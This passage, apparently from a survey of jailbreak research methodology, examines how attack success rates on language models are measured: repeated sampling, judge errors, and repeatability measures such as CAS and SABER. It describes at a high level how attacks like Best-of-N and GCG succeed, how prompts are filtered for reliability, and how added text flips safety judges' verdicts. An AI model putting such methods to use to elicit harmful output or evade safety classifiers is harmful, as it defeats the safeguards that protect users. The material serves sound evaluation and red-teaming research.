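Some of that success comes from drawing many answers and some from changing the input. To separate the two, Hughes and colleagues sent each unedited request 500 times at temperature 1, then sent 500 edited versions of it. On three leading models, the edited versions succeeded on between 3.5 and 22 times as many requests. At temperature 0, resending the unedited request hardly helped, but the edited versions still worked well, with success rates between 1 and 28 percentage points lower than at temperature 1. Changing the input can therefore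 replace much of the randomness from sampling.

These success rates are a very poor guide to how reliably any single prompt works. When Hughes and colleagues sent the successful prompts again, 100 times each at temperature 1, the average share of harmful answers ranged from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The paper gives the overall average as about 20%, 30% and 32% in different places, perhaps because some of these figures include image and audio attacks. The six figures for text attacks average 29%.

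A low success rate on reruns is expected, given how the method selects prompts. Suppose 99% of the edited versions work 1% of the time and the other 1% work half of the time. Strong prompts are so rare that they account for only about a third of first successes, so a prompt that has just succeeded will succeed again only about 17% of the time. One success is evidence that a prompt is better than average, but it may still be a weak prompt that succeeded by chance.

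At temperature 0, most prompts that had succeeded before either worked on nearly every rerun or failed on nearly every rerun. The average success rate was 15% to 52% depending on the model, only slightly higher than at temperature 1. A prompt can succeed once through an unlikely sample even though the model's most probable answer is a refusal. Rerunning that prompt at temperature 0 will then produce the refusal almost every time.

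Hughes and colleagues also looked for features that distinguished successful edits from unsuccessful ones and found no significant patterns. An attacker using this method can expect some version to work eventually, but has little control over which one.

### What the different answers contain

Answers to the same prompt differ both in whether they refuse and in how useful they are. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues studied this variation in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), using five attacks, 100 harmful requests and four open models. They saved the prompt from every step of each attack's search, sampled many answers to each prompt, and had a judge score each answer from 0 (harmless) to 1 (most harmful).

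The scores mostly fell into three clusters: refusals below 0.1, compliant but incomplete or irrelevant answers at about 0.3 to 0.5, and harmful answers above 0.5. The clusters remained throughout the search, so the prompts did not gradually turn mild answers into worse ones.

During a GCG search, the main change was in the share of refusals. Among answers that were not refusals, the harmful share stayed almost constant on three of the four models. The exception was a version of Llama 2 trained to return to a refusal after an affirmative opening.

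This limits how dependable an attack can become. Suppose half of the non-refusing answers are harmful. If a search raises the probability of not refusing from 10% to 80%, the probability of a harmful answer, $p$, rises from 5% to 40%. Even if the search removed every refusal, $p$ would only reach 50%.

Beyer and colleagues first attributed this pattern to the prefix objective, which rewards the opening of an answer rather than its content. But they found very similar curves for the REINFORCE version of GCG, which rewards harmful content. Using the same judge during the search and the final evaluation made little difference, and they have no explanation. REINFORCE's higher success rates may therefore come mostly from fewer refusals.

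The variation in answers also affects which models look robust. The table shows the percentage of requests on which GCG succeeded after 250 steps with the prefix objective. It gives results first for one sampled answer per request, then for 50, where a single harmful answer counts as success.

| Model | One answer | Any of 50 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37 | 79 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 20 | 87 |
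| Llama 2 7B, trained to recover | 4 | 52 |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 2 | 11 |

In tests by Beyer and colleagues, Gemma 3 looks more robust than Llama 3.1 with one answer per request, but less robust with 50. A second set of GCG results in their paper shows the same reversal, though the values differ. They attribute the reversal to Gemma's rare but severely harmful answers.

The two columns also roughly show how reliable the prompts were. If every Llama 3.1 prompt had worked 37% of the time, 50 answers would almost certainly have included a success for every request. But 21% of requests had none, so the successes must have been concentrated in the other 79%, which gives those requests an average $p$ of about 47% (37 divided by 79). The same calculation gives about 23% for Gemma. An attacker who needs one harmful answer and can try 50 times would do better against Gemma, while one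 who needs the next attempt to work would do better against Llama.

Temperature can also change how many requests get a harmful answer over many tries without changing how often a single answer is harmful. Beyer and colleagues sent Llama 3.1 the requests without an attack. With one answer per request, 12% of requests got a harmful answer at both temperature 0.7 and temperature 1. With 1,000 answers per request, 61% got at least one harmful answer at temperature 0.7 and 71% did at temperature 1.

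All of these percentages depend on a judge that often marked harmless answers as harmful. Two people reviewed 400 answers that the judge had scored as harmful. They agreed with the score for 59% of the answers from greedy decoding, and for 54% of the answers that were the only harmful-scored one among the samples. Beyer and colleagues published corrected success rates, which still show the reversal between Gemma and Llama. But the size of the correction is doubtful, because the single-answer rates fall by only about a fifth, while an agreement rate of 59% would imply a drop of about two fifths.

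## Deciding whether the answer is the intended one

An attack gives control only if the model's answers fall in the chosen set $S$, and researchers usually leave that decision to a judge. Their experiments therefore measure how often the judge accepts an answer, which has two parts:

$$\Pr[\text{accepted}] = \Pr[\text{accepted and } Y \in S] + \Pr[\text{accepted and } Y \notin S]$$

An attack's measured success rate can include both answers that match what the attacker chose and answers that don't. Only the matching answers are evidence of control. The rest can make up a large share, because most judges test for non-refusal or harm without a description of the chosen output. An attacker who wanted one kind of answer then gets credit for any harmful one.

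Judges also disagree about which answers are harmful. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) compared seven judges on the same answers and found a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.23, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, two recent judges gave success rates that differed by about 30% on each of two models.

### Four kinds of judge

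| Kind of judge | What it checks | Failures it can accept | Successes it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase matching | Whether a listed phrase appears | Nonsense, off-topic text, refusals in other words | Full answers that also contain a listed phrase |
| Trained classifier | Whether the answer resembles ones that people labelled harmful | Incomplete or unfaithful answers on the right topic | Harmful content in an unfamiliar style |
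| Graded rubric | Refusal, specificity and how convincing the answer is | Detailed answers that are wrong | Answers that the scoring model mistakes for evasion |
| Human labels | Whatever the instructions ask for | Errors that only an expert would notice | Borderline answers on which people disagree |

No fixed correction converts one judge's results into another's. Across eight attacks and three models, Nguyen and colleagues found average success rates of 68.3% with refusal-phrase matching, 20.0% with a trained classifier and 26.8% with a model that followed a rubric. Which of the last two was stricter depended on the attack. In 150 cases of DeepInception, which hides the request in layers of fiction, the classifier found no successes and the rubric judge found 56. For the translation attacks, the classifier found 94 and the rubric judge found four.

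The rubric came from StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark designed to exclude jailbreaks that avoid a refusal but give no real help. The scoring model decides whether the answer refuses ($r = 1$) or not ($r = 0$), then rates its specificity $s$ and convincingness $c$ from 1 to 5. The score is

$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

An answer with ratings of 4 and 4 scores 0.75, well above the 0.5 that Nguyen and colleagues required. The formula has no term for correctness, and the instructions tell the scorer to choose the higher rating when in doubt.

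In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) tested whether automatic judges accept convincing but wrong answers. They collected 154 answers in which models gave deliberately inaccurate help instead of refusing. A StrongREJECT judge accepted 95.5% of them, and four other judges accepted between 57.1% and 81.8%. Wu and colleagues did not check each answer for errors, so the judges may have been right to accept a few.

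People make mistakes too. In *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026), four annotators sorted jailbreak answers into six categories. Pairs of annotators agreed 85% of the time on about 40 answers from one model and 79% of the time on about 40 from another.

### Near misses that count as successes

Zhu and colleagues used their 800 hand-labelled GCG answers to test three common judges: the HarmBench classifier, a prompted model from the benchmark JailbreakBench, and a small model trained to give StrongREJECT scores. The judges overestimated success by up to 30 percentage points. On Gemma 2, a true success rate of 10% appeared as nearly 40%.

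The judges' errors came mostly from accepting incomplete and unfaithful answers, and none came from direct refusals. Zhu and colleagues suggest that developers built these judges around older models, which mostly either refused or gave harmful answers.

The table shows the percentage of cases in which each judge agreed with the human labels. The last row is Zhu and colleagues' own judge, whose instructions stress completeness and faithfulness.

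| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 93.5 | 84.5 | 92.5 | 76.0 |
| JailbreakBench | 93.0 | 84.0 | 88.0 | 77.0 |
| StrongREJECT | 94.5 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 82.5 |
| Zhu and colleagues' judge | 94.0 | 93.0 | 94.0 | 86.0 |

Agreement with people can overstate how good a judge is. Only about 10% of the attacks on Gemma 2 succeeded, so a rule that labelled every answer a failure would have agreed with people about 90% of the time, more often than any of these judges did. The agreement figure for StrongREJECT is also slightly inflated, because Zhu and colleagues chose StrongREJECT's cut-off score using the same 800 answers.

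Repeated sampling makes the problem worse. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each request 100 times without changing it. Refusal-phrase matching counted every request as successful at least once, while the classifier counted 80%, the rubric judge 50%, and a manual review about 42%. The manual figure is one author's informal estimate, but if it is roughly right, more than half of the successes counted by phrase matching were false.

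### When people check what a judge accepted

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger check in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They attacked four open models with 100 HarmBench requests, using five methods: repeated plain requests, GCG, its REINFORCE version, PAIR and Best-of-N. A trained StrongREJECT judge scored every answer. People then rated 6,642 of the answers it had accepted on a scale from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful.

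The paper counts 1,437 of these answers as harmful and 5,205 as harmless. It gives the harmful share as 78% and the harmless share as 22%, but these percentages appear to be swapped, since the paper also notes that ratings became rarer towards the harmful end of the scale. People therefore rejected nearly four in five of the answers that StrongREJECT had accepted. They rated compliance, not accuracy, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful.

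Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the answers, half of them harmful and half harmless, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1's answers to plain requests and 58% of those from the larger Gemma 3 model. Changing the cut-off score did not solve the problem, and neither did combining judges, because they sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong verdict.

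The comparison with a coin flip applies to a difficult subset of answers. People labelled only answers that StrongREJECT had accepted, which excluded most of the plain refusals that any judge would recognise and means the labels can't show how much harmful content StrongREJECT missed. But these answers would have counted towards a reported success rate, so errors on them matter more than errors on obvious refusals.

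Schwinn and colleagues corrected each attack's success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of accepted answers that are truly harmful. This lowered Best-of-N's rate the most. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest rate before the correction and the lowest after it. The method makes many attempts per request, which gives the judge many chances to accept an answer wrongly.

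Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several accepted answers per request. If a fifth of accepted answers are truly harmful and the errors are independent, one accepted answer has a 20% chance of being a real success, while ten have an 89% chance of including at least one. Collecting several answers helps show that an attack can work, but not that it works reliably.

*Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) cites this finding as evidence that researchers should audit judges, and *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis et al., 2026) extends the work to judges whose verdicts vary between runs. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) also builds on it but reports a much better result for one of the same judges, the HarmBench classifier. The classifier agreed with people on 90% of 596 answers from the set made to validate it. The two results are compatible because that set was not limited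 to answers another judge had accepted.

### Missed successes and attacks on the judge

Gao compared the classifier with three small general models that followed written instructions. Recall is the share of harmful answers that a judge catches. The last column is calculated from Gao's figures, which imply that people labelled about 45% of the answers harmful.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Answers labelled harmful (%) |
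|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.84 | 0.97 | 53 |
| Phi 3.5 mini | 0.81 | 0.65 | 36 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.94 | 0.17 | 8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.89 | 0.06 | 3 |

Gao, like Schwinn and colleagues, recommends multiplying a reported rate by precision. This lowers the classifier's rate from 53% to 44%, close to the human figure, but leaves the larger Qwen model's rate at 8% because it doesn't correct for missed successes. Dividing by recall as well would fix both errors on this set of answers.

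A classifier's precision depends on how often the attack works, so precision measured in one experiment doesn't carry over to another. If the classifier kept the same error rates and an attack succeeded 5% of the time, the classifier would accept about 20% of the answers. Multiplying that by the earlier precision of 0.84 would give an estimated success rate of 17%, more than three times the true rate.

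A judge can also agree with the reference judge on most answers while missing successful attacks. Bin Safi had eight models label 900 answers from Gemma 3 as refusals, evasions, compliance or gibberish. Llama 3.1 8B labelled none of them as compliance, whereas the reference judge found 128 compliant answers and another model found 179. Llama still agreed with the reference judge on 78% of answers, because most were clear refusals. It labelled 96 of the 128 compliant answers as evasions. Bin Safi suggests that small judges react to a fictional or historical framing and overlook the content, but did not test this directly. Publishing the number of answers in each category would at least show that Llama had labelled none as compliance.

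Text around a harmful answer can also mislead a judge. Gao took answers that each judge had correctly flagged and added harmless text without changing the harmful part. At least one addition reversed the verdict in 57% to 100% of cases for the three general models, though the 100% comes from only 16 answers. For the classifier the figure was 3.4%, but a gradient search using its weights reversed 21 of 30 verdicts. Two people reviewed a sample of 80 reversed verdicts, and all 80 answers still counted as harmful after the study resolved five disagreements. A judge could therefore score an attack that makes a model hedge its answers as a failure, even if the attack succeeded every time.

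### How an uncontrolled attack can look reliable

Nguyen and colleagues give an example of how a judge's errors add up over repeated attempts. Suppose an attack never succeeds, and the judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed answers at random. With 50 attempts per request, the judge accepts at least one answer for $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39.5%, of requests.

The number of attempts can also change which attack looks better. On Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues compared DeepInception with an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request. The rewriting attack led 64% to 32% when it could draw up to 25 answers and DeepInception could draw only one. When each could draw at most five, DeepInception led 66% to 16%. The new limit also gave the rewriting attack fewer separate searches, and nobody measured how much of the reversal came from judge errors.

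Requiring every attempt to succeed removes most random errors but not consistent ones. A judge that wrongly accepts 1% of failures at random will accept five in a row only once in ten billion trials. But suppose a suffix makes the model give a fluent, detailed and wrong answer every time, and the judge accepts 95.5% of such answers, as the StrongREJECT judge did in the test by Wu and colleagues. If the verdicts are independent, all five answers pass 79% of the time. If the judge instead accepts every wrong answer to some requests and none to others, all five pass for 95.5% of requests. The attack looks dependable in both cases, although an attacker who wanted a correct answer never received one and $C$ is zero.

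### What a judge of a chosen output has to check

Wu and colleagues propose that a useful answer must be relevant to the request, factually correct, in a workable order, and complete enough to act on. Their method, SEAV, splits an answer into steps, checks each one against web sources, works out which steps depend on others, and scores the whole answer. It accepted 42.2% of the deliberately inaccurate answers, fewer than any of the other five judges did.

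They tested sensitivity to order by rearranging the steps of 137 harmless how-to guides so that at least one step came too early. Of the guides each method had accepted in their original order, the StrongREJECT judge changed its verdict on 1.5% and SEAV on 61.0%. SEAV also changed 9.6% of its verdicts when the new order was still valid.

*JailMeter* (2026) requires a response to match the intent of the original question and answer it completely. It reports 97.27% accuracy on a human-labelled set that its developers built, so an independent test would be more informative.

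These methods check for a complete answer to the request, but the chosen output can be narrower, such as an answer in a certain format or one particular option among several harmful ones. A judge therefore needs the original request and a description of $S$ written before the attack, and it has to check that the same answer meets every requirement. The COLD-Attack experiments reported separate rates for harmful answers and correctly formatted ones, so the share of answers that were both is uncertain. Disclaimers and tone should affect the verdict only if $S$ mentions them. The judge should check whether instructions are correct, but may not need to do so for a threat, because the text itself does the harm.

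Giving an existing harm judge new instructions may not be enough. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini et al., 2026) tested 13 judges and found that they seldom changed their verdicts when a new definition of safety conflicted with the one they had learned. Judging whether an answer matches a description is a different task, and the same models might do it better. Researchers could find out by testing a judge on answers from the same attack and target model that comply with the request but lack something $S$ requires.

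## Measuring whether an attack works every time

Two attacks with the same attack success rate can differ greatly in reliability, and researchers can measure the difference only by sending each prompt more than once. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) recommends running every attack $m$ times against the target model, with an empty chat history each time, and reporting the share of successes for each attack.

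### Any success and every success

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts follows the formula from the first section. The chance that $k$ attempts all succeed is the product of their separate probabilities:

$$\text{any-of-}N = 1-(1-p)^N \qquad\qquad \text{all-of-}k = p^k$$

Different requests have different values of $p$. For a benchmark of $n$ requests, a researcher has to calculate each request's result first and then take the average:

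$$\text{ASR}_{\text{any}}(N) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^N\right] \qquad\qquad \text{ASR}_{\text{all}}(k) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i^k$$

Putting the average $p$ into the formulas gives the wrong answer unless all requests have the same $p$. The table shows two attacks with the same ASR on one attempt.

| Attack | One attempt | Any of 10 | All of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p = 0.5$ on every request | 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
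| $p = 1$ on half of the requests, 0 on the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The attack in the top row is better for an attacker who can keep trying until one attempt succeeds, while the other is better for an attacker who needs the next ten attempts to all work. For a given average $p$, more variation in $p$ between requests lowers any-of-$N$ success and raises all-of-$k$ success.

The average can also stay the same while the individual probabilities change. Chouldechova and colleagues estimated $p$ for each of 100 harmful requests at several temperatures. The average changed little except at the highest temperatures, but the individual values became much more varied as the temperature rose.

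In practice $p$ is unknown. If a prompt succeeds on $c$ of $m$ attempts, $(c/m)^k$ overestimates, on average, the probability that all $k$ attempts succeed. An unbiased estimate is the fraction of groups of $k$ attempts, drawn from the $m$, that contain only successes, $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{m}{k}$. For five successes in ten attempts and $k=2$, this gives 22%, compared with 25% from squaring one half.

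Even a perfect record is fairly weak evidence that an attack works every time. A prompt that works 74% of the time has a 5% chance of succeeding ten times in a row. To be 95% confident that a prompt's success rate is above 90%, a researcher needs 29 successes without a failure. To be equally confident that it is above 99%, the researcher needs 299.

Papers often compare attack success rates that allow different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. A larger sample would not fix the comparison, because the two rates measure different things. Beyer and colleagues distinguish single-trial from many-trial tests. GCG is normally a single-trial attack, in which the researcher tests only the final suffix. But Beyer and colleagues judged an answer at every step of the search, so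 the rates of 71% to 85% they found for different implementations of GCG are many-trial rates and don't show how often the final suffix worked.

### Ten verdicts instead of one

Monteuuis and colleagues had noticed that a prompt from a published attack might work on only five of ten attempts against the model it was built for, even when the attack's published ASR was 80%. They propose a stricter measure, Consistency for Attack Success (CAS). Let $r_j$ be 1 if the judge's verdict number $j$ is "harmful" and 0 otherwise. Then

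$$\text{CAS}(r,k) = \prod_{j=1}^{k} r_j$$

A single harmless verdict makes the product 0. The success rate at $k$ is the share of prompts with a CAS of 1, and $k=1$ gives the ordinary ASR.

The study tested four attacks: Best-of-N, PAIR, TAP and Crescendo. The targets were five open models: three Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and small models from Google and IBM. Two versions of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, served as judges. The requests came from JailbreakBench, and each attack ran with five seeds. The table summarises the results for 11 combinations of attack, model and judge.

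| What they changed | Effect on the success rate |
|---|---|
| Harmful verdicts required, from 1 to 10 | 12 to 24 points lower |
| Judge's temperature during evaluation, from 0 to 1 | 15 to 54 points lower |
| Target model's temperature during evaluation, from 0 to 1 | Up to 18 points, in no consistent direction |
| Attack seed | Up to 20 points in most cases, 50 in one |
| Passes required of a prompt during generation, from 1 to 10 | 12 to 30 points higher |

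PAIR's success rate fell from 96% to 80% when ten verdicts had to agree. The largest drop was 24 percentage points, for Best-of-N against the 70-billion-parameter Llama with the larger judge. The ranking stayed the same under the stricter standard, with PAIR ahead of TAP and TAP ahead of Best-of-N.

Monteuuis and colleagues attribute the whole decline to unstable judging rather than to the attacks. With the judge's temperature at 0, requiring ten verdicts gave exactly the same success rate as requiring one, in every combination. They also describe the repeated judge calls as a way to see how much the verdict varies for a fixed answer. If the target model had written a new answer for each verdict, some would probably have been refusals, and the success rate would have fallen even with a perfectly consistent judge.

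The main experiment repeats only the last stage, judging, so the decline of 12 to 24 points mostly measures disagreement between verdicts on the same answer. It does not estimate an attacker's chance of succeeding on all $k$ attempts. An appendix derives $p^k$, which is the right formula for repeated attempts on the same request, but the main experiment does not make such attempts. Setting the judge's temperature to 0 removes the disagreement without making the verdicts correct.

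The paper is also inconsistent about the 54-point effect. The introduction describes an increase in the success rate with one verdict, but the results section reports a decrease with ten. The decrease is more likely to be right because the results section gives the underlying figures for Crescendo, 86% and 32%.

The number of requests is also unclear. According to the main text, some of the variation between attack seeds comes from using a set of ten prompts, where one changed result shifts the success rate by ten percentage points. The appendix on confidence intervals gives 1,000 prompts. The figures in the main text probably come from the smaller set. Ten prompts with five seeds each would produce 50 results, so each result would change the pooled success rate by two points, and all four success rates quoted above and nearly all the differences are even numbers. However, a decrease of 15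 points does not fit this pattern.

None of the attacks was GCG, which uses a gradient search. Monteuuis and colleagues point out that gradient searches work differently from sampling-based attacks and may vary in a different way.

### Filtering finds reliable prompts

The last row of the table comes from a second procedure, CAS-gen, which runs during the attack's search for a prompt. Most attacks accept a prompt as soon as the judge finds one harmful answer. CAS-gen submits the prompt several times with different seeds and accepts it only if the judge finds every answer harmful. When Monteuuis and colleagues required ten harmful answers instead of one, the share of prompts that later received ten harmful verdicts rose by 12 to 30 percentage points.

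The filter selects for prompts with a high $p$ but does not change any prompt's $p$. In the earlier example, a search is equally likely to return a prompt with a $p$ of 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1. A prompt passes ten independent tests with probability $p^{10}$, which is 35% for a $p$ of 0.9, 0.1% for 0.5 and practically zero for 0.1. Of the prompts that pass, 99.7% therefore have a $p$ of 0.9.

If $m$ is the number of tests in the filter, the chance that an accepted prompt succeeds on $k$ new attempts is

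$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[p^{\,m+k}]}{\mathbb{E}[p^{\,m}]}$$

In the example, all ten new attempts succeed for about 12% of unfiltered prompts and 35% of filtered ones. No filter could do better here, because even the strongest prompt has only a 35% chance of succeeding ten times in a row. To exceed that rate, an attacker would need a search that produces stronger prompts.

Selection also requires the attacker to generate more prompts, on average between eight and nine to find one that passes. For a difficult request, there may be none. Such a request has to count as a failure, because dropping it would raise the success rate only by making the test easier.

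The final measurement must use new attempts, because the attempts used for selection are successes by definition. It should preferably also use a different judge, because repeating the test doesn't remove a judge's consistent errors.

### Predicting the result of many attempts

The counting method for all-of-$k$ success has an equivalent for any-of-$N$ success, but the any-of-$N$ version requires at least $N$ attempts per request, which takes a lot of compute when $N$ is 1,000. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents an estimator called SABER that needs far fewer attempts.

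A simple alternative, estimating each $p$ as the share of successes so far and putting it into the formula, is unreliable for hard requests. If $p$ is 0.5%, 100 attempts will all fail about 61% of the time. The estimate of $p$ is then zero, which implies that the attack will never succeed on that request, although the probability of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is above 99%.

SABER instead treats the values of $p$ for different requests as draws from a Beta distribution, whose density between 0 and 1 is proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$. A small $\alpha$ puts many values close to 0, and a small $\beta$ puts many close to 1. Feng and colleagues choose the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the observed numbers of successes most probable. A request with no successes then counts as evidence that its $p$ is low but not necessarily zero.

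Averaging $(1-p)^N$ over the Beta distribution gives the share of requests that remain unbroken. For large $N$ the result simplifies to

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{any}}(N) \approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Each doubling of the attempts multiplies the unbroken share by $2^{-\alpha}$. The version of SABER that worked best starts from the success rate measured at $m$ attempts and uses only $\alpha$ to extend it:

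$$\text{ASR}_{\text{any}}(N) \approx 1-\left(1-\text{ASR}_{\text{any}}(m)\right)\left(\frac{m}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

For instance, random text edits jailbroke GPT-4.1 mini on 83.3% of requests within 200 attempts, and the fitted $\alpha$ was 0.37. The formula predicts 90.8% for 1,000 attempts, and the measured rate was 92.6%.

Feng and colleagues tested three attacks, two target models and two judges on 159 HarmBench requests. They ran 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true rates, then gave the estimator only 100 of them. Its predictions for 1,000 attempts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the simple method. The estimator's errors were mostly underestimates.

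Their fitted distributions also say something about reliability, although Feng and colleagues used them only for any-of-$N$ success. Under a Beta distribution, the average of $p^k$ is

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{all}}(k) = \prod_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{\alpha+j}{\alpha+\beta+j}$$

The next table applies this formula to two attacks on GPT-4.1 mini: Best-of-N with random text edits, and ADV-LLM, a language model trained to write adversarial suffixes. The any-of-1,000 rates are measured, and the other two columns are calculated from the fitted values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

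| Attack | One attempt | Any of 1,000 | All of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | 27% | 75% | 9% |
| Random text edits | 15% | 93% | 0.3% |

ADV-LLM succeeds on more requests at first, but the random edits overtake it by the fifteenth attempt and eventually succeed on many more. The random edits are also far less reliable, and a benchmark that reports only any-of-$N$ success would rank them first without showing this. Each attempt is a complete rerun with a new prompt, answer and verdict, so the last column measures the reliability of the attack procedure rather than that of a single saved prompt.

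The Beta assumption passed a statistical test in nine of the 12 combinations. The other three tended to have too many requests with a $p$ near 0 or 1. This misfit matters more for all-of-$k$ success, which depends on how many requests have a $p$ very close to 1, and nobody has checked SABER's accuracy there. The basic model also implies that every request breaks eventually. If 20% of requests are unbreakable, perhaps because a filter always blocks them, the true rate cannot exceed 80%. Feng and colleagues describe an extension that adds a share of requests with a $p$ of exactly zero.

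Their tests also suggest how to divide a limited number of attempts among requests. With about 800 attempts in total (the paper says 8,000, but the numbers in each row of its table multiply to about 800), the average error was 2.98 points for 80 requests with ten attempts each, 3.46 points for 40 requests with 20 attempts each, and 3.42 points for 159 requests with five attempts each. In simulations with more requests available, about ten attempts per request again gave the most precise estimate of $\alpha$. After the first ten or so attempts on a request, a researcher usually learns more from trying a new request than from repeating the old one. This applies to predicting any-of-$N$ success across a benchmark. Showing that one particular prompt almost never fails still takes hundreds of attempts on that prompt.

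### Changing the attack's configuration

Most attacks have settings, such as the number of rounds or the style of argument, and a paper may report only the best combination. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two measures to go with that figure. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) shows how far the best configuration is above the average one:

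$$\text{VSM} = \frac{\text{best ASR}-\text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}$$

It is 0 if all configurations work equally well and approaches 1 if only one of many works. Union Coverage is the share of requests that at least one configuration broke.

Maple and colleagues tested PAIR in nine configurations, using three prompt templates with one, two or three rounds of rewriting each. On Mistral 7B, the best configuration succeeded on 69% of 100 requests and the average was 39.7%, so the VSM was 0.425. With three rounds, at least one of the three templates succeeded on 88% of requests. Maple and colleagues also tested 36 configurations of bijection learning, an attack that teaches the model a made-up code and then sends the request in that code.

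| Target model | Best ASR (%) | Mean ASR (%) | VSM | Union Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 52 | 7.1 | 0.86 | 85 |
| Mistral 7B | 81 | 15.9 | 0.80 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17 | 2.7 | 0.84 | 43 |

These results show that a headline ASR can be very unrepresentative of an attack. However, VSM depends on which configurations the researcher includes. On Mistral, most of the 36 configurations almost never worked. Keeping only the six that used the most successful level of encoding raises the mean to 65.7% and lowers the VSM from 0.80 to 0.19. Two attacks can be compared by VSM only if their lists of configurations are similarly broad, which is difficult to judge.

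Union Coverage is a form of any-of-$N$ success in which each attempt uses a different configuration. Maple and colleagues interpret the gap between Union Coverage and the best ASR as evidence that different templates break different requests. But PAIR's attacking model samples its text, so rerunning the same template would also have broken some new requests.

A rough calculation suggests that chance could explain most of the gap. With three rounds on Mistral, the templates succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of requests. If every request were equally difficult and the results were independent, at least one template would succeed on $1-0.47\times0.45\times0.31$, or 93%, of requests, slightly more than the measured 88%. With one round, the same calculation gives 49%, and the measured figure was 48%. The templates may still suit different requests, but showing this would require running each template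 several times and checking whether three different templates break more requests than three runs of the best one.

VSM and Union Coverage don't measure whether an attack works every time. In the notation $C(S,R)$, they let the configuration vary, while a test of repeatability holds it fixed and varies the seeds. A configuration with an ASR of 81% on 100 requests might succeed on the same 81 requests in every run, or on a different set each time.

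### Why repeats are not extra requests

Small benchmarks leave a lot of uncertainty even without these complications. Beyer and colleagues point out that common safety datasets contain only 100 to 500 harmful requests, and researchers often use 40 to 159 of them. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%.

Beyer and colleagues illustrate the problem with OpenAI's claim that its o1 model refused more harmful requests and wrongly refused fewer harmless ones than earlier models. They estimated the results for o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from a published chart. o1's advantage was statistically significant on 313 harmful requests ($p$-value about 0.004) but not on 250 harmless ones ($p$-value 0.12). When people judged the answers to the harmful requests, the models scored 92% and 90%, which was also not a significant difference.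 Beyer and colleagues still accept OpenAI's overall conclusion because larger internal tests support it. They treated the two models' results as separate samples, although both models received the same requests, so a paired comparison might have detected smaller differences.

Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that small datasets make research faster and cheaper, and that 50 requests can be enough to show a large effect.

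Rerunning an attack on the same requests looks like an easy way to get more data, but it helps less than it appears to. Let $n$ be the number of requests, $m$ the number of independent runs on each, and $p$ the chance that a run succeeds. If the requests are a random sample from a larger population, the variance of the measured ASR is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(p)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{m}\right)$$

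The earlier split of the variance also applies to differences between requests. Rerunning the attack on the same requests shrinks only the second term. The first term stays the same because the researcher still hasn't tested any other requests.

The two attacks at the start of this section are the extreme cases. With 100 requests and five runs each, the attack that works half the time on every request has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, the same as for 500 separate requests. The attack that always works on half of the requests has a standard error of 5 points, the same as for 100 requests with one run each, because the four extra runs repeat the first result. Treating all 500 results as independent would give 2.2 points in both cases. For the second attack, a nominal 95% confidence interval would then contain the true rate only about 62% of the time.

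Monteuuis and colleagues count each pair of a prompt and a seed as a separate result when they calculate their intervals, so 1,000 prompts and five seeds become 5,000 observations. The table uses the same Wilson formula to show how the interval around a measured success rate of 80% would change under different assumptions.

| Assumption | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts with five seeds, as 5,000 independent results | 78.9% to 81.1% |
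| Ten prompts with five seeds, as 50 independent results | 67.0% to 88.8% |
| Ten prompts, with seeds that always agree | 49.0% to 94.3% |

If the experiment used ten prompts, the correct interval is between those in the last two rows, depending on how similar the results are across seeds. Both of those intervals are too wide to distinguish attacks whose success rates differ by 10 percentage points.

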